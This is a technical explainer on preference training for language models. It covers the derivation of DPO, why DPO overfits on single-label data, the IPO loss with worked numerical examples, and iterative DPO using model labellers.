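# Iterative and online preference optimisation: SPIN, IPO, KTO and the limits of static DPO

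## Preference training, DPO and the static dataset

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a large language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better response in each pair labelled. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard method for making models helpful and well behaved.

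DPO usually trains a model on a static dataset. The responses and labels were collected once, often from other models, and the model generates no new responses during training. Since October 2023, researchers have tried to fix the weaknesses of this setup in two ways. IPO (identity preference optimisation) and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) change the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. Other methods change the data. SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) replaces the rejected responses with ones the model has just written, while iterative and online versions of DPO collect both new responses and new labels as the model changes.

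A language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Researchers call this distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it as $\pi(y|x)$.

### From imitation to comparison

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in internet text, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. The usual first correction is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good responses and the model learns to imitate them. But SFT needs skilled writers, and judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing a good one, so developers also train models on comparisons between answers.

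*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version of the full recipe, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. The SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. For the comparisons, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so ranking nine responses gives 36 comparisons.

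These labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so it makes more sense to speak of the probability that a person prefers A to B than of a settled fact. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, ties that probability to scores. It assumes that each response has a reward $r(x,y)$ and that

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

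Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Because only the gap matters, adding the same number to both rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged, and DPO depends on this.

Nobody observes the rewards directly, so RLHF trains a second network, the reward model, to estimate them. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the other response.

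### The RLHF objective

With a reward model in hand, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right],$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the reward that the policy's own responses earn on average. The second is a penalty for drift. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there for a reason: the reward model has seen only certain kinds of text, and its scores become unreliable outside them. It also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

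Most RLHF work optimised this objective with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. PPO works, but in *KTO* (2024) Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues describe it as often slow, largely because of the sampling, and quite unstable in practice.

Ouyang and colleagues noted that the recipe can be repeated by collecting new comparisons on the current best policy, fitting a new reward model and training again. In practice, most of their comparisons came from the supervised models, with some from models already trained with PPO.

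### Deriving DPO

RLHF first fits a reward and then searches for the best policy under it. A known formula gives that policy in terms of the reward, and Rafailov and colleagues inverted the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy.

For one prompt, the objective is the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$ over the policy's responses. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

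$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right].$$

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The normalising term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this definition reduces the quantity above to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. It is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, and more steeply when $\beta$ is small.

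As it stands the formula is of little practical use, because $Z(x)$ sums over every response the model could possibly write. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first logarithm, the log-ratio, compares a response's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model. The whole first term, $\beta$ times the log-ratio, is the implicit reward. The troublesome $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their rewards. It cancels. What remains is an expression for human preference that contains the optimal policy, the reference model and nothing else unknown. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and maximising the likelihood of the recorded labels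 gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(u_w - u_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $u_w = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}$ is the log-ratio of the preferred response, $u_l$ is that of the rejected one, and the average is over the dataset.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, writing the reward as a ratio of two policies does not limit the preferences or optimal policies it can represent. Two reward functions that differ by a term that depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and every family of such functions contains one that can be written as this ratio.

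Each gradient update on the DPO loss raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update's weight is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly and shrinks towards zero once they rank it correctly by a wide margin. When the researchers removed this weight, the language model could degenerate.

### When the two optima coincide

DPO and RLHF share an optimum only if the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward used in RLHF exactly minimises the reward-model loss. Azar, Rowland and colleagues restate these conditions in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) for the population form of the DPO loss, which uses the true preference probabilities rather than a finite sample of labels.

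The derivation also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, whereas a real network has a fixed architecture and its optimiser may stop short of the minimum. It requires comparisons that cover every response whose probability matters, because a response that appears in no pair contributes no term to the loss.

Even when all of this holds, the equality applies only to the end points of training, not to the steps between them. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that no theorem guarantees how much a given fall in the DPO loss raises expected reward.

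### One prompt, two responses

In a simple example of the DPO loss, one prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and a labeller has chosen A. The reference model gives each response a probability of 0.5, and $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting.

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model. Both log-ratios are then zero, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$. Suppose a small update moves A to 0.6 and B to 0.4:

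| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Probability of B | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Log-ratio of A | 0 | log(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 |
| Log-ratio of B | 0 | log(0.4/0.5) = −0.223 |
| Difference in implicit reward (β × difference in log-ratio) | 0 | 0.0405 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.673 |

The loss has hardly moved, because $\beta$ shrinks the difference in log-ratios tenfold before it enters the logistic function. The updated policy implies that labellers prefer A with probability $\sigma(0.0405)$, or 51%. If 60% of labellers prefer A, the reward gap is $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$ and the optimal policy favours A over B by a factor of $e^{0.405/0.1} = 1.5^{10}$, about 58 to 1, so A has probability 0.983. At this $\beta$, the exact optimum turns a mild preference among labellers into a near-certainty, even when the data contain no errors.

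The toy case has only two responses, so A must gain whatever probability B loses. A real model spreads its probability over an enormous number of responses, so both A and B can become less likely. Suppose the reference model gives A and B 0.05 each, and training takes A to 0.03 and B to 0.02. The ratio between them is again 3 to 2, so the loss is again 0.673. But A has become less likely, and half of the pair's probability has gone to responses that no labeller compared.

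DPO still worked well in its first tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's output beat the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledged open questions, including how over-optimisation (true quality falling while the training objective keeps improving) would appear in DPO, and whether a slight late decline in their dialogue experiment was an example of it.

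### Offline, iterative and online training

The DPO loss is a function of a prompt, two responses and a label. It doesn't depend on who wrote the responses or when, which is much of its practical appeal. The term "DPO" therefore specifies a loss but not how to gather the data.

Training is *offline*, or static, when the responses and labels all exist before it starts. *Iterative* training works in a few large rounds. In each round, the current policy generates responses, a labeller compares them, and the policy is trained on the result. *Online* training samples and labels continually, at or near every step. The labeller can be a person, a reward model, a language model acting as judge or an automatic checker. A response is *on-policy* if it comes from the current policy or a version very close to it.

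In the toy case, offline training reuses the pair A and B on every pass. An iterative run would pause during training to sample from the updated policy. It might then draw A and a third response, C, which a labeller would compare. The round-by-round protocol in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) adds the new pair to the earlier ones, so the dataset grows.

The same loss can be used in each of these settings. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares online and offline versions that share a loss function and differ only in where the responses come from. Surveys sort methods more coarsely. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists IPO and KTO as offline methods and iterative DPO as an online one. These labels reflect how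 the methods' inventors presented them, but the IPO loss also works on fresh samples.

A training method can easily have fresh responses without fresh preferences, or the reverse. Guo, Zhang and colleagues, who proposed an online form of DPO in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024), define learning as online when the current policy generates the responses and an accessible preference function, such as a person or a reward model, labels them. The PPO stage of RLHF meets this definition. But its reward model was usually trained on older comparisons, so *D2PO* (2024) describes such methods as online with respect to the policy but not with respect to preferences. SPIN is further from being online in preferences, because it generates new responses but collects no preferences at all.

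### Three weaknesses of static DPO

**The responses come from other policies.** In theory, DPO starts with pairs of responses sampled from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledged that practitioners would rather reuse public datasets, and they did so themselves. Their Reddit comparisons came from a different, though similarly trained, SFT model. Each of their 170,000 dialogues ended with a pair of responses from a large model that they could not identify. Training on such pairs may teach the policy to rank texts that it would almost never generate. Their remedy was to fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, which reduces the mismatch between the model and the data but does not eliminate it. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* describes the resulting limit: offline methods cannot move much beyond behaviour that the initial model and the preference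 data already represent well.

**A few labels can make preferences look certain.** Most pairs have only one label. Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that people prefer with probability 0.8. With only a few labels, it can easily win every recorded comparison, and the estimated preference is then 1. Three independent labellers would all choose it about 51% of the time ($0.8^3$). In the toy case, where A has a single vote over B, the DPO loss keeps falling as B's probability goes to zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. This overfitting problem led Azar and colleagues to propose IPO. More passes over the same data cannot correct it, because the data do not record how often people would have chosen B.

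**Errors that develop during training never receive a label.** Suppose probability shifts from A and B to C, a fluent summary with an invented fact in it. No pair contains C, so the loss has no term that lowers its probability. PPO would sample C and have the reward model score it, though a reward model fitted to older comparisons may score it inaccurately. Guo and colleagues distinguish the initial shift, between the model that wrote the dataset and the model about to train on it, from the gradual shift as the policy moves away from its starting point. Sampling every pair from the reference model would remove the initial shift, but the gradual one would still grow with each update. How much these shifts reduce quality is an empirical question, although Tang and colleagues found that offline training reached a lower peak quality than online training on all four of their datasets.

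Among the later methods, IPO addresses the false certainty. KTO affects it only indirectly, by accepting good-or-bad labels that are cheaper to collect. SPIN replaces other models' rejected responses with the policy's own but adds no preference labels. Iterative and online DPO both add the policy's own responses to the data and get its new errors labelled.

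## October 2023: IPO and the overfitting of DPO

DPO overfits when each pair of responses has only one preference label. In October 2023, Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind traced this to the function that converts a preference probability into a reward. Their method, IPO, replaces that function with a bounded one and leaves the data unchanged.

### The ΨPO objective

RLHF and DPO both assume that a separate score for each response can stand in for comparisons between responses. To examine that assumption, Azar and colleagues wrote an objective, called ΨPO, in terms of preference probabilities alone:

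$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The formula omits the prompt because the argument applies to one prompt at a time. $p(y \succ y')$ is the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $\mu$ is the distribution that supplied the responses in the dataset. $\Psi$ can be any non-decreasing function, and it sets how much the objective rewards a given probability of being preferred. $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises drifting from the reference model.

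RLHF and DPO correspond to choosing $\Psi$ to be the logit, $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, the inverse of the logistic function $\sigma$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $p(y \succ y') = \sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$, so $\Psi(p(y \succ y')) = r(y) - r(y')$. Averaging over $y'$ leaves $r(y)$ minus a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. This gives the RLHF objective, and DPO has the same optimum.

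In an appendix, Azar and colleagues show that DPO and RLHF share an optimum whenever some finite reward function minimises the reward-model loss, even if preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. This condition fails when preferences are unanimous.

### Why a preference of 1 defeats the KL penalty

The logit is very steep near 0 and 1, and at exactly 1 it is infinite. Raising a response's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to its logit. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31, although this changes the outcome of fewer than one comparison in a hundred.

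The optimal policy for any $\Psi$ has the same form as in RLHF, with the average of $\Psi$ in place of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi(p(y \succ y'))\big]\right).$$

If everyone prefers A to B, the reward gap between them is infinite, and dividing it by $\beta$ leaves it infinite. So however large $\beta$ is, the optimal policy never produces B, even if the reference model produced it half the time.

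Preference datasets normally record unanimous preferences, even though true unanimity may be rare. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the vast majority of these datasets either use a single rater or release only the aggregated choice. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) show in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that with one pair and one label per prompt, the minimisers of the DPO loss do not depend on the reference model.

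RLHF uses the same labels but seems to overfit less. Azar and colleagues attribute this to underfitting in the reward model. A perfect fit would need an infinite reward gap between A and B, but developers regularise the reward model, so training ends with a finite gap. If that gap is 2, the policy stage multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{2/\beta}$, which is 7.4 at $\beta = 1$ and about 485 million at $\beta = 0.1$. The increase is very large at the smaller value, but $\beta$ still controls it. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

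DPO users can stop training early instead. Hu and colleagues argue that such constraints explain why DPO models still resemble their reference models in practice. But early stopping also undermines the claim that DPO finds the RLHF optimum, because the derivation assumes unconstrained minimisation. In a small simulation, they added the same penalty on the policy to both DPO and RLHF. The two learned policies were almost identical without the penalty and differed more as it grew.

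### Deriving IPO

Azar and colleagues looked for a bounded $\Psi$ and took the identity, $\Psi(q) = q$. The first term of the objective is then simply the probability that the policy's response beats one drawn from $\mu$. Write $w(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}[p(y \succ y')]$ for a response's average win rate. The optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{w(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

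Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the exponent can never be infinite.

Reinforcement learning could optimise this objective with $w(y)$ as the reward, but someone would have to estimate $w$ first. The alternative is to follow the DPO derivation and solve for the policy. Define the log-ratio gap between two responses as

$$h_\pi(y, y') = u(y) - u(y'), \qquad u(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

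The normalising constant cancels, as it did in DPO, and the optimal policy satisfies $h_{\pi^*}(y, y') = (w(y) - w(y'))/\beta$ for every pair. IPO treats this equation as a regression target and minimises the squared error:

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \mu}\left[\left(h_\pi(y, y') - \frac{w(y) - w(y')}{\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

A dataset contains labels, not win rates. Let $I$ equal 1 if the labeller prefers $y$ and 0 otherwise. Azar and colleagues replace the target with $I/\beta$. This looks like a mistake, because the average of $I$ for a given pair is $p(y \succ y')$, which generally differs from $w(y) - w(y')$. The replacement works because $h_\pi$ is itself a difference between $u(y)$ and $u(y')$, the same function applied to each response. When the square is expanded, the policy and the target appear together only in their product, and both targets give that product the same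 average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h_\pi\, I\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[h_\pi\,(w(y) - w(y'))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(2w(y) - 1)\,u(y)\big].$$

The two losses therefore differ only by a constant. The proof requires $y$ and $y'$ to be independent draws from the same distribution, which they aren't if a dataset always pairs a strong model's response with a weak model's.

Each recorded comparison enters the loss twice, once as $(y_w, y_l)$ with $I = 1$ and once in reverse with $I = 0$. With $h = h_\pi(y_w, y_l)$, the average of the two squared errors is

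$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(h - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\right)^2 + h^2\right] = \left(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4\beta^2}.$$

One copy pulls the gap towards $1/\beta$ and the other pulls it towards zero, so the best compromise is halfway. Dropping the constant gives the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(y_w, y_l)}\left[\left(h_\pi(y_w, y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

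At $\beta = 0.1$ the target gap is 5. The gradient raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one when the gap is below 5, and reverses when it is above 5. Under the DPO loss, the gradient never reverses.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that IPO's squared error can destabilise gradient descent, because both $1/(2\beta)$ and the reference model's own log-ratio can be arbitrarily large. Azar and colleagues' published algorithm multiplies the loss by $\beta$, so the initial gradient with respect to the gap has the same size at every $\beta$. But the gradient still grows in proportion to the distance from the target, whereas DPO's has an upper limit.

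### DPO and IPO on two responses

In the earlier example, the reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, $\beta = 0.1$, and the data is drawn evenly from the two. If 80% of people prefer A, its average win rate is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.65$, because half of its comparisons are with itself and it wins half of those. B's average win rate is 0.35. The optimal gap is $0.3/0.1 = 3$, so IPO multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^3$, about 20, while DPO multiplies them by $4^{10}$, about 1.05 million.

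| Share who prefer A | DPO: odds multiplied by | DPO: probability of A | IPO: odds multiplied by | IPO: probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 58 | 0.983 | 2.7 | 0.731 |
| 0.8 | 1.05 million | 0.999999 | 20 | 0.953 |
| 1 | infinity | 1 | 148 | 0.993 |

IPO does not recover the true preference from a single vote. If 80% of people prefer A but the dataset holds only one vote, for A, IPO trains towards odds of 148 rather than 20. That error is about sevenfold, while DPO's is unlimited. More votes would shrink IPO's error. If ten votes split eight to two, eight would pull the gap towards 5 and two towards −5, for an average of 3, which corresponds to odds of 20.

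*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the same rule for noisy labels, with the target becoming $(1 - 2\varepsilon)/(2\beta)$ if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong. Its experiments on clean labels tested the basic target at five values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.2. After 1,000 training steps, the gaps were 45.9, 26.2, 8.0, 3.3 and 4.9, against predictions of 50, 25, 10, 5 and 2.5. The first four follow the predicted trend, but the last is nearly twice its prediction, a discrepancy the paper attributes to measurement noise.

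The table makes IPO look more strongly regularised than it has to be, because the same $\beta$ regularises the two methods to different degrees. When a preference is close to even, DPO's optimal gap is four times IPO's at the same $\beta$, so IPO at $\beta = 0.025$ behaves much like DPO at $\beta = 0.1$. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024), which places both methods in one family of convex losses, also finds that the squared loss needs a smaller $\beta$ than the logistic loss. An experiment that gives both methods the same $\beta$ therefore compares two strengths of regularisation as well as two losses. Changing $\beta$ does not, however, remove the infinity in the table's last row.

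### When the optimum is unique

Azar and colleagues proved that if $\mu$ and the reference model have the same support, meaning that they give positive probability to the same responses, then among policies with that support the squared-error loss has a single minimum, at $\pi^*$, and no other local minima. They write the policy in terms of logits, the raw scores that a softmax converts into probabilities. The loss is quadratic in these scores and stays flat only when every score changes by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

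Their counterexample shows why the condition matters. The reference model is uniform over three responses, but the dataset compares only two of them. The loss fixes the ratio of their probabilities but does not constrain the third response, so infinitely many policies reach zero loss, including some that give the third response almost all the probability. Much the same problem arises with language models, because a typical dataset compares only a few of the responses they could give.

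Even with full support, IPO's optimum depends on the distribution $\mu$ from which the dataset's responses were drawn. A response that beats weak answers 90% of the time and strong answers 40% of the time has an average win rate of 85% if nine-tenths of the dataset is weak, but 45% if nine-tenths is strong. Under Bradley-Terry, DPO's exact optimum does not depend on this mix, because the opponents' average reward cancels. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) treats $\mu$ as a sampling strategy and analyses how IPO's optimum varies with it. The current policy can also generate the responses, as in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), so that $\mu$ changes during training.

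### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on bandit problems, in which a policy chooses among a few fixed options. In the main tests the policy was a softmax over three numbers. They trained it for 18,000 steps and repeated each setting with ten random seeds.

One dataset in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* compared each pair of three options once: *a* beat *b*, *b* beat *c*, and *a* beat *c*. DPO put all the probability on *a* at every $\beta$ tested, while IPO avoided that extreme when regularisation was strong. The paper also examined an option that never wins a recorded comparison. DPO drove its probability to zero regardless of $\beta$, while under IPO the drop depended on $\beta$. The paper describes this case as much more common in real data, since a small dataset drawn from a huge space of responses will contain many responses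 that never win.

Another test used four options. Option 1 beat option 2 with probability 0.99 but lost to option 3 with probability 0.75, and option 4 beat each of the others with probability 0.75. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO chose option 1 and IPO chose option 4. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to the 0.99 preference, but the DPO loss alone does not explain the result. If every pair appears equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their average win rate, which is 0.69 for option 4 and 0.50 for option 1. Something else, perhaps uneven sampling, probably contributed.

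None of these tests involved a language model, and Azar and colleagues left that to future work. In a similar simulation, Hu and colleagues generated preferences from a target policy with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then trained with a $\beta$ of 0.00001. DPO and IPO both put all the probability on the best response. IPO makes $\beta$ effective on unanimous data, but with a small enough $\beta$ the policy still gives only one answer.

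### One target for every pair

At $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's target gap is 5 whether the preferred answer is slightly better phrased or the rejected one is dangerous. *C2-DPO* (2025) rewrites the loss as a classification problem in which every preferred response has the soft label $\sigma(1/2)$, or 0.62. In effect, IPO treats each recorded winner as if 62% of people would choose it. As a result, according to Rho's *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), IPO strengthens the signal when the true reward gap is below ½ and weakens it when the gap is above ½, which may be too conservative for informative pairs.

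A uniform target does not always produce uniform results, because pairs share the model's parameters. For log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities depend linearly on a set of features, *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that IPO reduces to ordinary linear regression:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,(X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top \mathbf{1}.$$

Each row of $X$ holds the difference in features between a preferred and a rejected response, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones because every pair has the same target. Suppose there is just one feature, and exactly one response in each pair has it. The feature gets the full weight of $1/(2\beta)$ if that response is always preferred, and zero weight if it is preferred half the time. This averaging should also help a language model, but less if the model is large enough to memorise individual pairs.

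Other methods set the strength pair by pair. ODPO, which *AMaPO* (2025) includes in its survey of margin-based losses, bases each pair's margin on the difference between two scores from an external reward model. Rho also trains a reward model first, then uses its scores to weight the DPO loss, giving close pairs more weight than obvious ones. Both methods bring back the reward model that DPO was meant to eliminate. On Reddit summaries, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Rho's method beat IPO, DPO and β-DPO, a variant that adjusts $\beta$ for each batch. It beat β-DPO by about 5% at standard sampling temperatures and by 11.3% when sampling was highly random. These results come from one independent researcher testing his own method on one task.

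The same uniformity is a problem across prompts. A reference model may already match human preferences on some prompts and do badly on others. Hu and colleagues prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that if minimising the DPO or IPO loss improves performance on the bad prompts, it must worsen performance on the good ones. Their alternative, TYPO, has one term, $\log\big(1 + \pi(y_l)/\pi(y_w)\big)$, that fits the preferences without using the reference model, and a second that penalises departures from the reference model on samples from that model. In a simulation with two prompts and three responses to each, only TYPO improved performance on the bad prompt while preserving it on the good one.

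### A ratio does not fix the probabilities

Jiang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, object that DPO and IPO control only the ratio between two responses' probabilities. The preferred response A and the rejected response B can therefore both become less likely under either method. If both start at a probability of 0.05 and $\beta = 0.1$, the IPO loss is zero when A has fallen to 0.01 and B to about 0.000067. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the KL regularisation fails in IPO as well.

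*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) finds that DPO's optima can include policies that give almost no probability to any preferred response in the training set. In its example with a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, training moves probability away from the preferred response and towards sequences made up only of the tokens that most distinguish it from the rejected one. IPO's target limits the gap between the two responses, but it does not stop both from becoming less likely.

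It is less clear how often this undoes IPO's regularisation. *Generalized Preference Optimization* also reports that the offline penalty and the KL divergence differ in general, but finds them correlated when training starts from the reference model. For a firmer constraint, Jiang and colleagues add a term that raises the probability of the text used to train the reference model, which requires no new samples. *Cal-DPO* (2024) adds a term that calibrates the implicit reward and can also be combined with the IPO loss. Both terms limit the drift, but neither provides labels for the responses that gain probability.

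### Pairs that stay misranked

A model can reach zero IPO loss on a pair and still consider the rejected response more likely. Chen and colleagues show that this happens whenever the reference model favours the rejected response by a factor of more than $e^{1/(2\beta)}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the threshold is 148 to 1. Small differences per token can exceed this, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If two responses have 200 tokens each, and one's tokens are on average 3% less likely, that response is about 440 times less likely overall.

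With a single vote on a pair, DPO's exact optimum would correct any pair that the reference model misranked, because it sends the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one to infinity. Actual training stops far short of that. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. At the point of lowest validation loss, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had misranked.

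Misranking may not make a model worse. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They found that it rose together with win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's output, while the model stayed close to the reference model. As the model moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. A method that penalises drift is also meant to keep some of the reference model's judgements.

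Lowering $\beta$ to 0.05 would raise the threshold to about 22,000 to 1 but would weaken the regularisation that IPO was designed to preserve. Chen and colleagues instead recommend starting from a stronger reference model or using iterative and on-policy versions of DPO.

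## December 2023 onward: DPO repeated on fresh, newly labelled responses

IPO changes how strongly a model learns from each recorded comparison, but it cannot supply comparisons for responses that become likely only during training. The obvious remedy is to pause training, sample new responses from the current model, label them and run DPO on them. Anthropic and Meta had already repeated RLHF this way with PPO, and from December 2023 researchers did the same with DPO.

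### The loop

The method needs an SFT model, a set of prompts and a labeller. It can also start from an existing preference dataset. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample $N$ responses to each from the current policy $\pi_t$.
2. Have the labeller score or compare the responses.
3. Form one or more pairs $(y_w, y_l)$ for each prompt, and drop any prompt whose responses tie.
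4. Train the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss, or another preference loss, to get $\pi_{t+1}$.
5. Keep the old reference model or replace it with $\pi_{t+1}$, and return to step 1.

The size of the batch determines whether the training is iterative or online. *LegalDrill* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning in small models, still describes the method as $T$ rounds of this kind, in which a stronger teacher model can help generate the preference data. Any responses the teacher writes are new but not on-policy.

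### One round on one prompt

Suppose the prompt asks for a summary of a Reddit post. The current policy writes four summaries, and a reward model scores them:

| Summary | Reward score | Log-probability under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and short | 1.8 | −42 |
| Accurate but wordy | 1.1 | −45 |
| Misses the main point | 0.4 | −40 |
| Fluent, with an invented fact | −0.9 | −38 |

The summary with the invented fact is the worst one, and also the one the policy is most likely to write. Most systems pair the best response with the worst, so the short summary becomes $y_w$ and the one with the invented fact becomes $y_l$. Their scores differ by 2.7, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that 94% of people would prefer the short summary. Only 67% would prefer it to the wordy one.

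As before, the loss starts at 0.693. Suppose training raises the short summary's log-probability from −42 to −41 and lowers that of the summary with the invented fact from −38 to −45, making the second summary about 1,100 times less likely. The log-ratios are now 1 and −7, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the difference in implicit reward is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.371.

This works only because the reward model gave the summary with the invented fact a low score. If it had given that summary the top score, the same step would have made the error more likely. The DPO loss also discards information from the labeller, since it never uses the two middle responses and treats a score gap of 2.7 the same as a gap of 0.1.

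### Models as labellers

Having people label every round is slow and expensive, so the first systems used models to label the responses. In *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced the name "iterative DPO" and tested the method on AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following benchmark with human preferences and a reward model. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 demonstrations, then trained it with DPO on 10,000 human-labelled pairs. This model wrote four responses to each of 20,000 further prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst to form a new pair. They then started again from the SFT model and trained it on the old and new pairs together.

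AlpacaFarm's automatic judge compared each model's answers with those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. DPO on the human pairs alone won 50.2% of the time, and iterative DPO won 53.6%. AlpacaFarm's own PPO model, trained on human preferences, won 48.5%. The second stage of iterative DPO also added 20,000 prompts, so the gain from 50.2% to 53.6% can't be attributed to fresh sampling alone.

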